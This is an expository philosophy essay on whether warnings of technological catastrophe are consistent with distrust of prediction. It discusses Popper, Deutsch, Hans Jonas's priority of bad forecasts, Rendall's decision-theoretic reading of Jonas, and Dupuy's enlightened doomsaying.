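# Can one predict catastrophe while distrusting prediction?

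## What the objection says and why prediction is distrusted

In debates about the risks of technology, a catastrophe is an outcome so large and lasting that nobody can correct it afterwards. Human extinction is the clearest example. Philosophers, physicists, economists and engineers have warned that catastrophe might come from sources such as genetically modified crops, particle colliders, greenhouse gases and artificial intelligence. Many who give these warnings also distrust forecasting. They dismiss experts' reassurances because, they say, the system is too complex to model or the technology has no precedent to learn from, but they still warn that it may end in disaster.

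Critics reply that a warning of this kind refutes itself, because whoever cannot foresee a good outcome cannot foresee a bad one either. Written out, the objection is short:

1. Nobody can predict where a powerful new technology will lead.
2. To warn that it may lead to catastrophe is to predict where it will lead.
3. So anyone who accepts premise 1 has no ground for the warning.

The conclusion follows only if "predict" means the same thing in both premises, which is doubtful. Premise 1 is believable if predicting means naming the outcome that will occur or giving it a trustworthy probability. In that sense, premise 2 is false of most warnings, since "this may kill everyone" does not name the outcome that will occur. A critic can make premise 2 true by letting "predict" cover any claim about the future, including claims about what may happen. But premise 1 then becomes the claim that nobody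 knows anything about where the technology will lead. Few critics would want to go that far, since it would undermine the engineer's promise of benefits as well as the warning.

So the argument fails as it stands. The worry behind it is harder to dismiss, because critics who use the argument often mean something else.

### Contradiction, symmetry and selectivity

Three different charges tend to run together here, and they need different answers.

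The objection is that someone who warns of catastrophe while distrusting prediction asserts and denies the same thing. Because this is a point of logic, the person can answer it by giving one consistent reading of both statements. For example, an engineer does not contradict herself if she says, "I can't tell you which bolt on this bridge will fail, or when, but don't drive a lorry over it."

The charge of symmetry is that even if the warner is consistent, we may have no more reason to expect catastrophe from acting than from refraining. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might leak one, or it might find the vaccine that stops the next pandemic. If our ignorance is symmetric in this way, the warning doesn't support holding back, since holding back may be the fatal choice. The physicist David Deutsch makes this charge in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls the policy of avoiding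 everything not known to be safe "blind pessimism" and objects that it assumes the present state of things is safe, even though ships of familiar design also sink.

The charge of selectivity is that, though the warner has some evidence of danger, he demands far more evidence from the optimist than from himself. For example, he rejects an economic model that shows mild damage because nobody has tested it, but accepts an equally untested model that shows collapse. Critics have made a similar charge against one version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. This version gives evidence of harm more weight than evidence of safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports Harris and Holm's (2002) complaint that discounting evidence in only one direction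 distorts a person's beliefs and may do more harm than good in the long run.

One of these complaints can apply to a person without the others. Someone who distrusts all forecasts equally and has no evidence either way is not selective, but her ignorance is symmetric, so nothing supports her warning. Someone who has good evidence of danger but dismisses good evidence of safety is selective, though his ignorance is not symmetric. Showing that a warning is consistent does not answer the complaint about selectivity or the one about symmetric ignorance.

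### Believing in a disaster and guarding against it

Decision theorists have terms for different kinds of not knowing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "risk" for cases where we know an action's possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities, "uncertainty" for cases where we know the outcomes but have only vague or partial probabilities, or none, and "ignorance" for cases where we do not know all the outcomes. Many writers use "deep uncertainty" whenever nobody can give well-founded probabilities, whether or not all the possible outcomes are known.

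Russian roulette is a case of risk, because the player knows both outcomes and can work out the chance of each by counting chambers. The astronomer Martin Rees compared technological progress to this game in *Our Final Century* (2003), where he put the odds of civilisation lasting the century at no better than even. A commenter on *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future*, a forum post about a 2011 talk by Deutsch, points out that Rees's odds were for getting through the century "without a serious setback", which is a milder claim than survival. Deutsch thinks the comparison is a mistake because what happens to civilisation depends on what people will think of and do, including ideas that nobody has had yet. We can't list the outcomes, so we can't assign probabilities to them.

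Not everyone accepts that there is such a state. Another commenter on the post, who had asked Deutsch a question at the talk, offers a betting argument. Suppose I name odds on some proposition and force you to bet, but let you choose your side. As I vary the odds, you will switch sides at some point, and that point looks very much like your probability. The argument shows that people under pressure will act on a number, but not that anything supports the number. One person who switches at one in six and another who switches at one in six thousand may have no evidence that would bring them closer together. People call this lack of evidence deep uncertainty.

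Deep uncertainty matters less to somebody deciding what to do than the objection requires. Most people who buy fire insurance believe that their houses will not burn down. They buy it because houses sometimes do burn, a fire would ruin them, and they can afford the premium. Whether to believe that a disaster will happen depends on the evidence, but whether to guard against it also depends on how bad it would be and how much the precautions cost. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner uses insurance as his everyday example when he defends a precautionary rule for cases where likelihoods are unavailable or very unreliable. The Rio Declaration, produced by the United Nations' environment conference in 1992, relies on the same idea. Under the declaration, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective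 measures.

The difference between believing that a disaster is likely and guarding against it also gives the warner a partial defence against the charge of selectivity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some authors distinguish ordinary science, which aims at truth, from regulatory science, which aims chiefly at avoiding harm. A regulator may act on weaker evidence of danger than a journal would accept. The defence works as long as the lower standard governs action. If the warner also applies it to his beliefs, and tells people that the disaster *is* likely because it would be terrible, Harris and Holm's complaint applies in full.

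There has to be some lower limit on the evidence for a threat, because one can imagine a catastrophe resulting from anything, including taking precautions. An outcome that nobody has ruled out, but for which nobody has any positive evidence, is a mere possibility. The philosopher David Resnik tries to set the limit with a version of the precautionary principle on which we should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. He counts a threat as plausible when there are scientific arguments for it, which might rest on analogy, precedent, explanatory power or coherence with what we already know. Resnik stresses that plausible does not mean probable, so a threat can pass his test even if we think it almost impossible. This standard is generous and leaves a great deal to the judgement of whoever applies it, though it does require an argument.

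### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The best-known reason for accepting premise 1 comes from Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, his term for social theories whose proponents claim to find laws of historical development and use them to predict the next stage. Marx's theory was a leading target.

Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on Popper's book, sets out the refutation of historicism in its preface. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow, so we cannot predict the course of history. There can therefore be no scientific theory of historical development on which to base predictions, and the historicist project fails.

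The argument depends on the step about scientific knowledge. Popper defends it with the remark that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". In the blog post's example, if somebody in 1957 had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, and there would have been nothing left to foresee. Popper granted that this remark is not a proof. He said he had a proof, which he later published in *The Open Universe* (1982), that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

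The argument is strong, but it applies only to the content of future discoveries. People can still know that discoveries will come, and they can work out what existing discoveries can do. A physicist in 1957 could not have described the internet, but he could have said quite a lot about what a war with that year's hydrogen bombs would be like. Popper says he has ruled out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may affect it. For a new technology that extent is large, because the technology and the defences people will build against it are both part of that growth.

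### Deutsch on prophecy and pessimism

Deutsch adopts Popper's argument. He reserves "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and calls any claim to know what is not yet knowable "prophecy". He adds that prophecy tends to err towards pessimism.

Deutsch's main example is Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population would outrun food. Malthus was roughly right about population in the following century but quite wrong about food, which grew faster still. Deutsch argues that population growth depended little on new knowledge while growth in the food supply depended on it a great deal, so Malthus could foresee only the first. In *The Bright Side*, an extract from the book, Deutsch finds the same mistake in the fear that longer lives would overcrowd the planet. It is easy to calculate what each additional person would need, but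 nobody can know what that person would contribute to solving the resulting problems. A forecaster who works with today's knowledge therefore counts the whole problem and leaves out any solution not yet discovered.

Deutsch's argument explains convincingly how Malthus went wrong, but it is harder to defend as a general law. If the future is unknowable, it is unclear how Deutsch can know which way our forecasts will miss, an objection raised in the forum post on his talk. He can answer that he is describing a method, and that a method which leaves out unknown solutions must err towards pessimism. But the same method also leaves out unknown problems, and Deutsch himself says that we cannot predict most of the problems we will meet. Leaving those out makes a forecast too optimistic, and nobody can say which omission is larger.

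One of Deutsch's own examples shows errors of both kinds. In *Against Bayesianism*, the interviewer Joe Walker asked him why the future of civilisation is unpredictable in principle, and Deutsch gave the example of someone in 1900 trying to forecast energy production. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear power. If someone had told him about it by magic, he might have concluded that the world would need far less fossil fuel by the middle of the century and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. That forecast would also have been wrong, this time too optimistic, because he could not have foreseen an environmental movement hostile to nuclear power.

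Past forecasts have erred in both directions. Deutsch told Walker that nineteenth-century speculation about the future more often overestimated progress than underestimated it, and he dates the turn to pessimism to the twentieth century. Walker's collection of old books about the future includes both *The Population Bomb* and a volume that predicted American growth would continue very aggressively into the twenty-first century. The bias Deutsch describes seems specific to forecasts where the danger comes from known causes and the remedy needs an invention. Worries about running out of something are usually of this kind. When the danger would itself come from an invention, nobody can count on learning of the danger before the remedy.

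### What conditional predictions allow

In the same preface, Popper writes that his refutation leaves room for testing social theories, including economic ones, by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. A column from the Mises Institute, a research body devoted to free-market economics, contrasts the form of prediction Popper approves of, "if you want A, do B", with the form he condemns, "A will happen".

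Most warnings take, or can be put in, the acceptable conditional form "if people do this, that may follow." Deutsch concedes that neither Malthus nor Rees meant to prophesy, and that both were warning that we are doomed unless we solve certain problems in time. He objects that this has always been true. That is a fair complaint against a warning that singles out our century, but it is much weaker than the charge of self-refutation.

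The conditional form also explains how a warning can be right although nothing happens. If people heed it, they do not do the dangerous thing, and the prediction is never put to the test. (A warning that prevents what it foretells raises puzzles of its own, around which the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built a theory.)

Deutsch's practice is more permissive than his talk of prophecy suggests, because he accepts even gloomy forecasts if the forecaster has a good explanation. He told Walker that we may predict the orbit of Mars, provided nobody decides to move it, and that, according to our best theories, human activity is changing the atmosphere and will change it more. He accepts a calculated probability that a rock from the asteroid belt will strike the Earth, because a good explanation lies behind it, but denies that there is any such figure for objects from more distant regions.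 For the same reason, he rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He even praises a book from around 1970 that argued that the Soviet Union would collapse in about 1984, because the author explained why the system could not last.

Still, the conditional form is not enough for someone warning of a catastrophe. According to the Mises Institute column, we test a conditional prediction by doing B and seeing whether A happens. When A is an irreversible catastrophe, that experiment is too dangerous to run. We can test only parts of the prediction, such as whether a virus spreads between ferrets or whether a gas traps heat, and must rely on theory to get from those parts to the whole.

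The other difficulty is that warnings tend to leave out a condition. "If we build this, it may destroy us" generally means "if we build this, and nobody finds a defence in time". Whether somebody will find one depends on the growth of knowledge, which Popper argued can't be predicted. A warner who says that no defence will come is therefore prophesying in Popper's sense, as is an optimist who says that one will. The warner's claim is easier to justify if he says only that no defence exists now and that the danger may arrive before one does.

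### The comparative claim

Someone warning of catastrophe can influence a decision without estimating its exact probability. It may be enough to show that catastrophe is more likely under one option than under another.

An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells for another purpose, shows how one can know this while knowing very little else. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. People can add iron acetate to the water or leave it alone. Scientists hold three opinions: the lake will recover only if people add the iron, it will recover either way, or it will die either way. Nobody can say how likely any of these opinions is to be true.

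Suppose one of the three opinions must be right. Under at least one of them, adding iron saves the lake, and under none does it kill the lake. So the lake is at least as likely to die if people leave it alone as if they add iron, and more likely if there is any chance the iron would work. This holds whatever probabilities we assign to the three opinions. The argument needs conditional predictions ("if this opinion is right, then adding iron will do that") but no forecast of whether the lake will live.

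The comparison doesn't settle what to do. Iron acetate will also harm the land animals that drink from the lake, and Hansson thinks the cautious choice is not to add it, because the worst possible result of adding it is both a dead lake and sick animals. But this is a disagreement about harms, and people can have it without disagreeing about who can predict the future.

Hansson's example leaves out the opinion that the lake would recover if left alone and that the iron would kill it. Once that opinion is added, the comparative claim holds only if there is better reason to think that the iron would save the lake than to think that it would kill it. Otherwise we are back with symmetric ignorance. Putting numbers on the two opinions would not help without evidence behind the numbers. A warner who wants to escape the charge of symmetry therefore has to show why there is less reason to expect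 caution to backfire than to expect it to help. General remarks about how little we know cannot do that, since they support both expectations equally.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing beads from an urn. White beads are beneficial discoveries, a black one destroys civilisation, and sooner or later somebody will draw a black one unless we take drastic precautions. Deutsch replied, in the interview with Walker, that every white bead we draw reduces the number of black ones left in the urn, because fundamental knowledge also protects us against dangers we haven't thought of. He concludes that we should draw faster. His claim that catastrophe is more likely if research slows down is comparative, as Bostrom's is.

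Deutsch's evidence is that a little more knowledge of hygiene or farming would have saved many lost civilisations, and that no civilisation has ever perished from too much science. He offers this record partly as a concession to opponents who reason from track records. He also told Walker that the future is never like the past, so by his own principles he can't put much weight on it. The record is also weak evidence about technologies that no earlier civilisation had. Bostrom's urn is only a metaphor, and it gives no reason to think there are black beads in it. Deciding between the two men would require knowing something about particular dangers and defences, and how quickly each is likely to arrive.

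## Hans Jonas's rule that bad forecasts take priority

The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) proposed a rule for decisions in which nobody can find out in time how likely a danger is. Under this rule, if some people forecast a great benefit from a new technology and others forecast a catastrophe, we should act on the forecast of catastrophe.

Jonas was a German Jew who studied with Martin Heidegger in the 1920s, emigrated in 1933 and later joined the British army to fight Nazi Germany. He defends the rule in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), which was the first book he had written in German since leaving, according to Franzini Tibaldeo's *The Heuristics of Fear* (2015). The English edition, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, came out in 1984. The University of Vienna's extracts from the German text, *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, begin with his thesis that the promise of modern technology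 has turned into a threat, or has become inseparable from one.

### How technical power leads to the rule

Jonas had already set out the first part of the argument in an essay, *Technology and Responsibility* (1973). Earlier moral philosophers could concentrate on what people did to those around them, because human action didn't reach much further. Modern technology lets people damage the whole biosphere, so they are now responsible for it too. To act responsibly, we would have to foresee effects on that scale. Jonas argues that we can't, because the knowledge we use to predict lags behind the knowledge we use to build. He concludes that "ignorance of the ultimate implications becomes itself a reason for responsible restraint". He calls this restraint second best to wisdom.

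With what the book adds, the whole argument runs as follows:

1. People can now do things whose effects reach the whole planet and the distant future.
2. They cannot reliably foresee those effects.
3. The effects might include the end of humanity, or of any life we would recognise as human.
4. Humanity must go on existing, so nobody may gamble with its existence.
5. So when forecasts conflict on a matter of this size, people should act on the bad one.

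Jonas relies on step 2 openly. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017), a draft paper for a Cambridge workshop, quotes the preface of the English edition. There Jonas says that the size of the stakes and "the insufficiency of our predictive knowledge" together lead to a "pragmatic rule" of giving "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". He is blunter in the body of the German text, where he writes that uncertainty threatens to make ethics useless for dealing with the future, and that this uncertainty must become the occasion for a new principle.

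The objection that catastrophic warnings refute themselves is strongest against Jonas's rule. Most people who warn of a disaster expect better forecasts to support them, but Jonas uses the poor quality of our forecasts as a premise. A critic can add that the argument is symmetrical, since ignorance about the effects of *not* building something should equally be a reason to build it. Step 4 doesn't answer this objection, because we can be quite sure that humanity must not end and still have no idea which choice would end it.

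### What fear can teach

Jonas calls his method the "heuristics of fear" because it uses fear to help us find out what we value. He thinks we know what we do not want much sooner than we know what we want. For example, someone who has never asked herself what makes a life human may discover her opinion by picturing a world in which parents order their children's characters from a catalogue. As in any thought experiment, she can imagine this world without believing that it is coming.

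The charge of self-refutation does not apply to fear used in this way, because nobody is forecasting anything. In a passage that Franzini Tibaldeo quotes, Jonas calls the heuristics of fear "an extremely useful first word" in the search for goodness, but not the last. His ethics rests on a theory about the value of life, and fear helps people notice what that value requires of them. Franzini Tibaldeo adds that some readers wrongly take fear itself to be the foundation.

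Jonas also wanted a new science, which he called comparative futurology, to work out the distant effects of what people are doing now. Its predictions would be conditional, the kind Popper allowed, and would make a warning more specific than a vague dread of machines.

Jonas did not expect the new science to remove the uncertainty. A minister deciding whether to license a technology might receive one study in which it feeds the world and another in which it ruins the soil, with nothing to show which is right. Both studies may help her see what she cares about, but she cannot determine from them whether to grant the license. Jonas meant the priority of the bad forecast for this situation, where somebody has to decide and the available evidence cannot settle the question.

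### Three reasons for the priority

Jonas has three reasons for siding with the bad forecast. One is that large gambles rarely succeed, because there are far more ways to spoil a complicated thing that works than to improve it. Evolution works despite this because its steps are small and most of them are discarded. Modern technology takes large steps quickly, which leaves little time to discard the bad ones.

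This argument is the most promising reply to the critic because it needs so little foresight. It even gets stronger as foresight gets worse. The less an inventor can foresee the distant effects of a change, the more those effects resemble the effects of a random change, and random changes to a working system usually do harm. If that is right, not knowing the effects of a change doesn't make good and bad ones equally likely, and our ignorance counts against making large changes.

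However, the reply works only if the system is in working order. A doctor who has no idea what a pill does has a good reason to keep it from a healthy patient, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a dying one. Jonas has to assume that humanity would be reasonably safe if it left things alone, and Deutsch objects to this assumption. The assumption has some support, since people survived for a very long time without modern technology. But billions of people now depend on modern farming and medicine, so halting technical change would also be a large step with effects that nobody can foresee.

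Jonas also argues that technological change accumulates until nobody can correct it. Once an economy has grown up around a technology, people depend on it, and each further step becomes harder to refuse. *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas, reports that he contrasts this gradual process with nuclear war. A nuclear catastrophe would result from particular acts that people can choose not to commit, whereas the damage from everyone's ordinary use of technology builds up without any such act, and people would have to change how they live to prevent it.

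This second argument relies on a forecast, though a rough one. We can know that a habit will be hard to break without knowing what it will eventually do to us. The argument is strongest as a case for delay, because we can usually build next year what we decide not to build this year, but we often can't undo what we have built. This advantage of waiting holds as long as nothing terrible happens in the meantime.

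Jonas does not distrust all forecasts, and he seems to have known this. Shiavault's book chapter *Aristotelian Perspectives For Post-modern Reason (i)* quotes his remark that one certainty remains, "itself a prognosis", namely that political spontaneity will always be necessary because events never conform to plan. He also grants that at some times "hope and daring rather than fear and caution should lead", but says that ours is not one of them. The priority of fear therefore depends partly on a diagnosis of the present age, which somebody could challenge with evidence.

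The remaining reason is moral. Nobody knows all the consequences of what he does, so everyone who acts gambles to some extent with other people's interests. Jonas thinks a person may sometimes stake everything that others have, but only to avert the greatest evil, never to bring about the greatest good. In the University of Vienna extracts, he argues that this rules out the great ventures of technology, because people undertake them for progress, not to save what exists or end what is unbearable. Jonas also thinks nobody may ever stake the existence of humanity as a whole, or what he calls the essence of man.

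This ban rests on a duty to ensure that humanity exists. *On the Outcry of Mute Things* explains why Jonas needs such a duty. Under many theories of justice between generations, we must not leave our descendants a ruined planet, but we would not wrong them by making sure they never existed. Jonas grounds the duty in a metaphysical argument that being is better than non-being. Bertrand Guillaume's mostly sympathetic study, *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019), holds that Jonas never establishes the rational metaphysics he relies on. Most readers will probably agree, even without this metaphysics, that human extinction would be terrible.

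The distinction between averting evil and pursuing good is more troublesome, since it sorts technologies by what people want from them, which may differ from what they do. A cheap source of energy developed for profit may prevent a famine, and a laboratory trying to stop a pandemic may cause one. If *failing* to develop something might also end humanity, the ban on staking humanity forbids both choices, and we can't apply it until we know which is more dangerous.

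### Well-grounded fears and fearful fantasies

Jonas saw that people can imagine a disaster resulting from anything, so he gives priority only to "well-grounded possibilities of disaster", which he distinguishes from "mere fearful fantasies". These take priority over hopes "even if no less well grounded". The phrase covers hopes that are as well grounded as the fears and, if read strictly, as Rendall reads it, hopes that are better grounded.

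Rendall adapts an example from the philosopher Jon Elster that shows why the distinction matters. Television broadcasts could conceivably attract visitors from outer space, who might destroy the Earth. Most people would call this a fantasy and go on broadcasting, even though the outcome is as bad as any that Jonas feared. The badness of the outcome therefore can't distinguish a serious fear from a fantasy. The difference has to lie in the evidence, such as a known mechanism or measurements of an early stage of the harm, and using such evidence means foreseeing something.

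The weaker Jonas takes foresight to be, the less room he has for such evidence. If nobody can say anything about the distant effects of technology, nobody can tell a well-grounded fear from a fantasy, and the requirement is empty. The requirement makes sense if people can say what a technology can do and how damage might spread, even if they can't say what will happen in the end or how probable it is. A physicist in 1957 was in this position with the hydrogen bomb.

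Jonas must have meant the weaker claim about our ignorance. He wanted a science of distant effects, and in the 1973 essay he calls knowledge a "prime duty", which would be odd if knowledge were impossible to get. *The Wisdom of Fear*, an article on fear and political authority in Jonas, links the fear he recommends to a scientifically realistic image of catastrophe.

On the weaker claim, though, if people know enough for some of their fears to be well grounded, they also know enough for some of their hopes to be. An agronomist who can explain how a new crop might ruin the soil can often also explain how it might prevent a famine. So the limits of foresight do not by themselves favour fear over hope, and Jonas has to rely on the other half of his premise, the size of the stakes.

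### Godard and Werner

In 2002 the French economist Olivier Godard published an essay whose title means "The dead end of the apocalyptic approach to precaution". He argues that this kind of precaution is inconsistent. Rendall, who cites Godard, explains the difficulty using Pascal's wager.

Pascal argued that we should try to believe in God because, if God exists, believers gain eternal bliss. Eternal bliss has infinite value, and infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the wager is supposed to work however unlikely God's existence is. One standard objection is that there might be another god who eternally punishes people for believing in Pascal's. Even if that god is also unlikely, the expected loss is infinite too, so belief has both infinite positive and infinite negative value, and we can no longer use the calculation to decide whether to believe.

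Precaution has the same problem if any possible catastrophe outweighs every benefit. Going ahead with a technology might end in catastrophe, but so might refusing it, so the rule forbids both. It is therefore inconsistent as a guide to action, since it forbids even the caution it was supposed to support.

Jonas made himself more vulnerable to this objection by applying his rule to so many threats. Besides extinction, he wanted to rule out any risk to the essence of man, and people disagree about what that is. He also counted nuclear reactors, along with nuclear weapons, among the apocalyptic threats. But a country that replaces its reactors with coal plants adds to global warming, which people also have good reason to fear. Both options then come with a bad forecast, so giving priority to bad forecasts doesn't settle which to choose.

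The German philosopher Micha Werner, in "Risiko und Rationalität" (2003), asks when caution is called for. Rendall cites him among the authors who discuss Jonas's imperative as a rival to cost-benefit analysis. A cost-benefit analyst multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk. Jonas allows no benefit to justify a risk to humanity as a whole. But Rendall also cites Werner in arguing that nobody needs to do a new cost-benefit calculation in every case. This reduces the difference between the two methods, because an analyst may have good reasons of her own to ban certain gambles outright.

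Rendall, citing Godard and Werner, concludes that the imperative must apply only to a small number of truly apocalyptic risks. That would prevent the paralysis, but somebody would then need evidence to decide which risks qualify. The priority of the bad forecast can't settle that question, since it applies only to risks that already qualify.

### Whether possibility is enough

Guillaume defends Jonas without making such a list. He is answering the common claim that Jonas formulated the precautionary principle, and he argues that Jonas's approach differs from it in how it deals with uncertainty. Under the precautionary principle, a government takes provisional measures and adjusts them as scientists learn more. On Guillaume's reading, Jonas thinks the uncertainty will never go away, so he takes the worst case as his guide as long as it is possible, whatever its probability.

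Guillaume describes this as absorbing the uncertainty of science into the certainty of metaphysics. Scientists may never be able to say what a technology will do to our descendants, but Jonas thinks we can be certain that there must be descendants and that they must be human. He holds that when we can't know how a technology will affect them, we must imagine the effects and be afraid.

This answers the charge of contradiction. It also explains why Jonas wanted more than a policy that officials could relax after weighing the economic costs. Guillaume regards that leeway as the weakness of the precautionary principle.

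But we can be certain what we must protect without knowing what threatens it. A mother may be certain that her child must live but not know whether an operation or a long wait is more dangerous. If the mere possibility of disaster is enough to rule out an option, she must refuse both, and Godard's objection still applies. Guillaume's reading also makes Jonas's words "well-grounded" redundant. Rendall borrows an example from the philosopher Neil Manson, in which cuts in greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, the depression brings militarist regimes to power, and the regimes fight a nuclear war. This outcome is possible, and about as bad as any could be. Guillaume would hardly accept it as a reason to keep emissions high, but he would have to appeal to its likelihood to explain why not.

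### Reading the rule as advice

Rendall instead argues that Jonas's rule concerns what we have practical reason to do, whatever we have reason to believe, and that Jonas, like Pascal, is recommending a bet. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of Jonas in the Claremont Review of Books, also treats prediction as having a practical purpose, since Jonas says that people prophesy doom to prevent it.

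In one of Rendall's examples, a doctor has two drugs for a patient with moderate acne. Drug A will relieve the acne without curing it. Drug B has a 90% chance of clearing it up and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The doctor rightly prescribes drug A, even though she believes drug B would probably turn out best and does not predict that it would kill the patient.

Another of his examples shows how we can act on a forecast that we think is probably wrong. Suppose two advisers disagree about whether your house will burn down next year. The optimist puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and the pessimist puts it at 1 in 1,000. You think the optimist is more likely to be right, by 60% to 40%. Insurance would pay you $500,000 after a fire, and it costs $200. If you simply went along with the optimist, you would value the policy at $50 and turn it down. But if you give each adviser the weight you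 think he deserves, the chance of a fire is

0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046,

and the policy is worth 0.00046 × $500,000, or $230. (This simplifies Rendall's own sum a little.) You should buy the insurance, as the pessimist advises, although you think he is probably wrong about the risk.

This is a good answer to the charge that Jonas contradicts himself, and a partial answer to the charge of selectivity. The pessimist's forecast gets more weight in the decision only because ignoring it would do more harm if it turned out to be right.

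Rendall's method doesn't always favour the more frightening forecast. In his example, a senator is deciding whether to vote for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One adviser says that Saddam Hussein has weapons of mass destruction and is likely to use them. Another says that he has them but that the United States can deter him, and a third says that he has none and that others can stop him from getting any. The senator gives the first adviser a 40% chance of being right and each of the others 30%. The alarming forecast is the most plausible, but Rendall concludes that she should vote against war, because there is a 60% chance that peace is the better policy. A politician who applied Jonas's rule carelessly might have voted for war. Jonas could reply that this threat was not apocalyptic, but fear of a future attack can tempt people into preventive wars even when the stakes are much higher.

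The insurance sum and the senator's vote both depend on probabilities, but Jonas designed his rule for people who lack reliable ones. Rendall thinks a rational person must still work with her best estimates, even if they rest on "a flimsy analogy or a vague hunch". He also drops the idea that human extinction would be an infinite loss and treats the loss as enormous but finite.

A little algebra shows why he has to. Let *L* be the loss if catastrophe happens, *p* its probability if we go ahead, *q* its probability if we hold back, and *B* the benefit of going ahead. We should hold back when

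(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *B*.

If *L* is infinite, both options have an infinite expected loss whenever *p* and *q* are above zero, so comparing expected losses can't favor either one. If *L* is finite, even a very small difference between *p* and *q* can matter. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, a difference of one in a million amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A larger *L* makes it more important to know which option is more dangerous, but it doesn't show which one is. If *q* is larger than *p*, the same *L* is just as strong an argument for going ahead.

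Rendall thinks our ignorance is symmetric in most cases, but he makes exceptions for a few threats, including climate change and nuclear war. The mechanism of climate change is well understood, and both theory and evidence give us reason to think that higher concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous than lower ones. For threats like these, he thinks we should follow Jonas's imperative as a standing rule and refuse the gamble, so that nobody gambles lightly.

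Jonas can be defended without relying on calculation. The Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study presents an argument that the experts' usual rules fail common-sense tests of rationality when the risk is catastrophic, and that the heuristic of fear may be a more reliable guide. The first claim may well be true. Supporting the second would require comparing the two methods' results, which is hard to do for catastrophes that have never happened.

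Rendall's version of the rule is defensible, but Jonas would have to give up a lot to accept it. He wanted to derive the priority of fear from the size of the stakes and the weakness of our foresight. Rendall's version still relies on the size of the stakes, but it applies only where our foresight is good enough to show that one option is more dangerous than another. Jonas's appeal to ignorance remains mainly in his argument that large, hasty changes to a working system tend to go wrong, which requires evidence that the system is working.

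Rendall concedes that apocalyptic threats are likely to multiply as technology develops, and that Jonas's rule could then become far more restrictive. But he argues that extreme caution would be the only reasonable policy in a world full of such threats, and that the fault might lie with technological development rather than with the rule. He may be right if caution would reduce the threats, but its defenders would have to show this for each one.

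## Jean-Pierre Dupuy's plan to prevent catastrophe by announcing it

If people act on a forecast of disaster, as Jonas advised, and avoid it, the forecast looks false and the person who made it looks like a crank. A prophecy is self-defeating if it fails to come true because people believed it. Critics who say that nobody can foresee disaster raise the separate question of whether the warner had grounds for the forecast. A warner with excellent grounds may still look wrong afterwards because people listened.

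Jonas writes on page 120 of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, that "it would be the height of injustice later to deride the 'alarmists'" because things didn't turn out so badly. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy also quotes the last clause of this remark in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), where Jonas adds that the alarmists' blunder *may* be their merit. Jonas was right to say only "may", since someone who forecasts a flood every year could use the same defence whenever no flood comes.

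Dupuy has spent more than twenty years on the problem behind this remark. He says that a prophet of doom who wants to be effective must be a false prophet, announcing a future that he knows his announcement will prevent. His proposed solution is a theory he calls "enlightened doomsaying", set out in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), translated as *How to Think About Catastrophe*.

### Knowing and not believing

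In his 2005 talk *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy says the real obstacle to acting on a threat is that people can't believe the worst will happen, even when they know it will. Governments often explain their failure to act by saying that the science is uncertain, which he calls at most an alibi.

As evidence, Dupuy says that before anyone spoke of precaution, governments acted only after a catastrophe. He cites an English researcher's finding that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think it has a solution. He also quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson, to whom war with Germany had seemed "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible" until it broke out in August 1914. Bergson was then struck by how easily it had become real.

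These examples show that disbelief is common, but not that it is the main obstacle. A minister may be convinced that the climate is warming and still do little, because her voters would pay for a policy that mostly benefits other people.

Dupuy's confidence about what we know is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the talk. He argues that the new threats are unpredictable in principle, partly because, as Popper said, nobody can predict what depends on future knowledge. But he also says that our way of life can hardly last another half-century, and that "none of what I have just said is uncertain". Critics of doomsaying complain about this combination.

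The two claims are compatible if Dupuy means that we can know a course is unsustainable without knowing how or when it will end. An investor may be sure that a bubble will burst without knowing when. But some of his reasons also depend on predicting what people will find. He says that no official scenario contains a realistic way of getting through the 2040s, which is alarming only if nobody finds one in the meantime. He concedes that new technology might remove many of the obstacles, though he expects it to bring risks of its own.

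### From branching time to projected time

Most of us think of the future as a set of branches, and what people do determines which one becomes real. Dupuy calls this picture "occurring time". Someone who warns of a disaster describes a bad branch so that people will take another. If they do, the disaster remains something that could have happened but didn't.

Dupuy finds nothing illogical in this, but he thinks it weakens warnings. A disaster on a branch that nobody has taken never seems quite real. If people prevent it, it still seems impossible, and their efforts look wasted.

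His alternative is "projected time", in which we imagine ourselves after the catastrophe, looking back at the present, and treat the future as fixed. Any event that doesn't happen now or later then counts as impossible. But the future still depends on us, because our reactions to what we expect help bring it about. A forecaster therefore has to find a forecast that comes true after people have heard it and reacted, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

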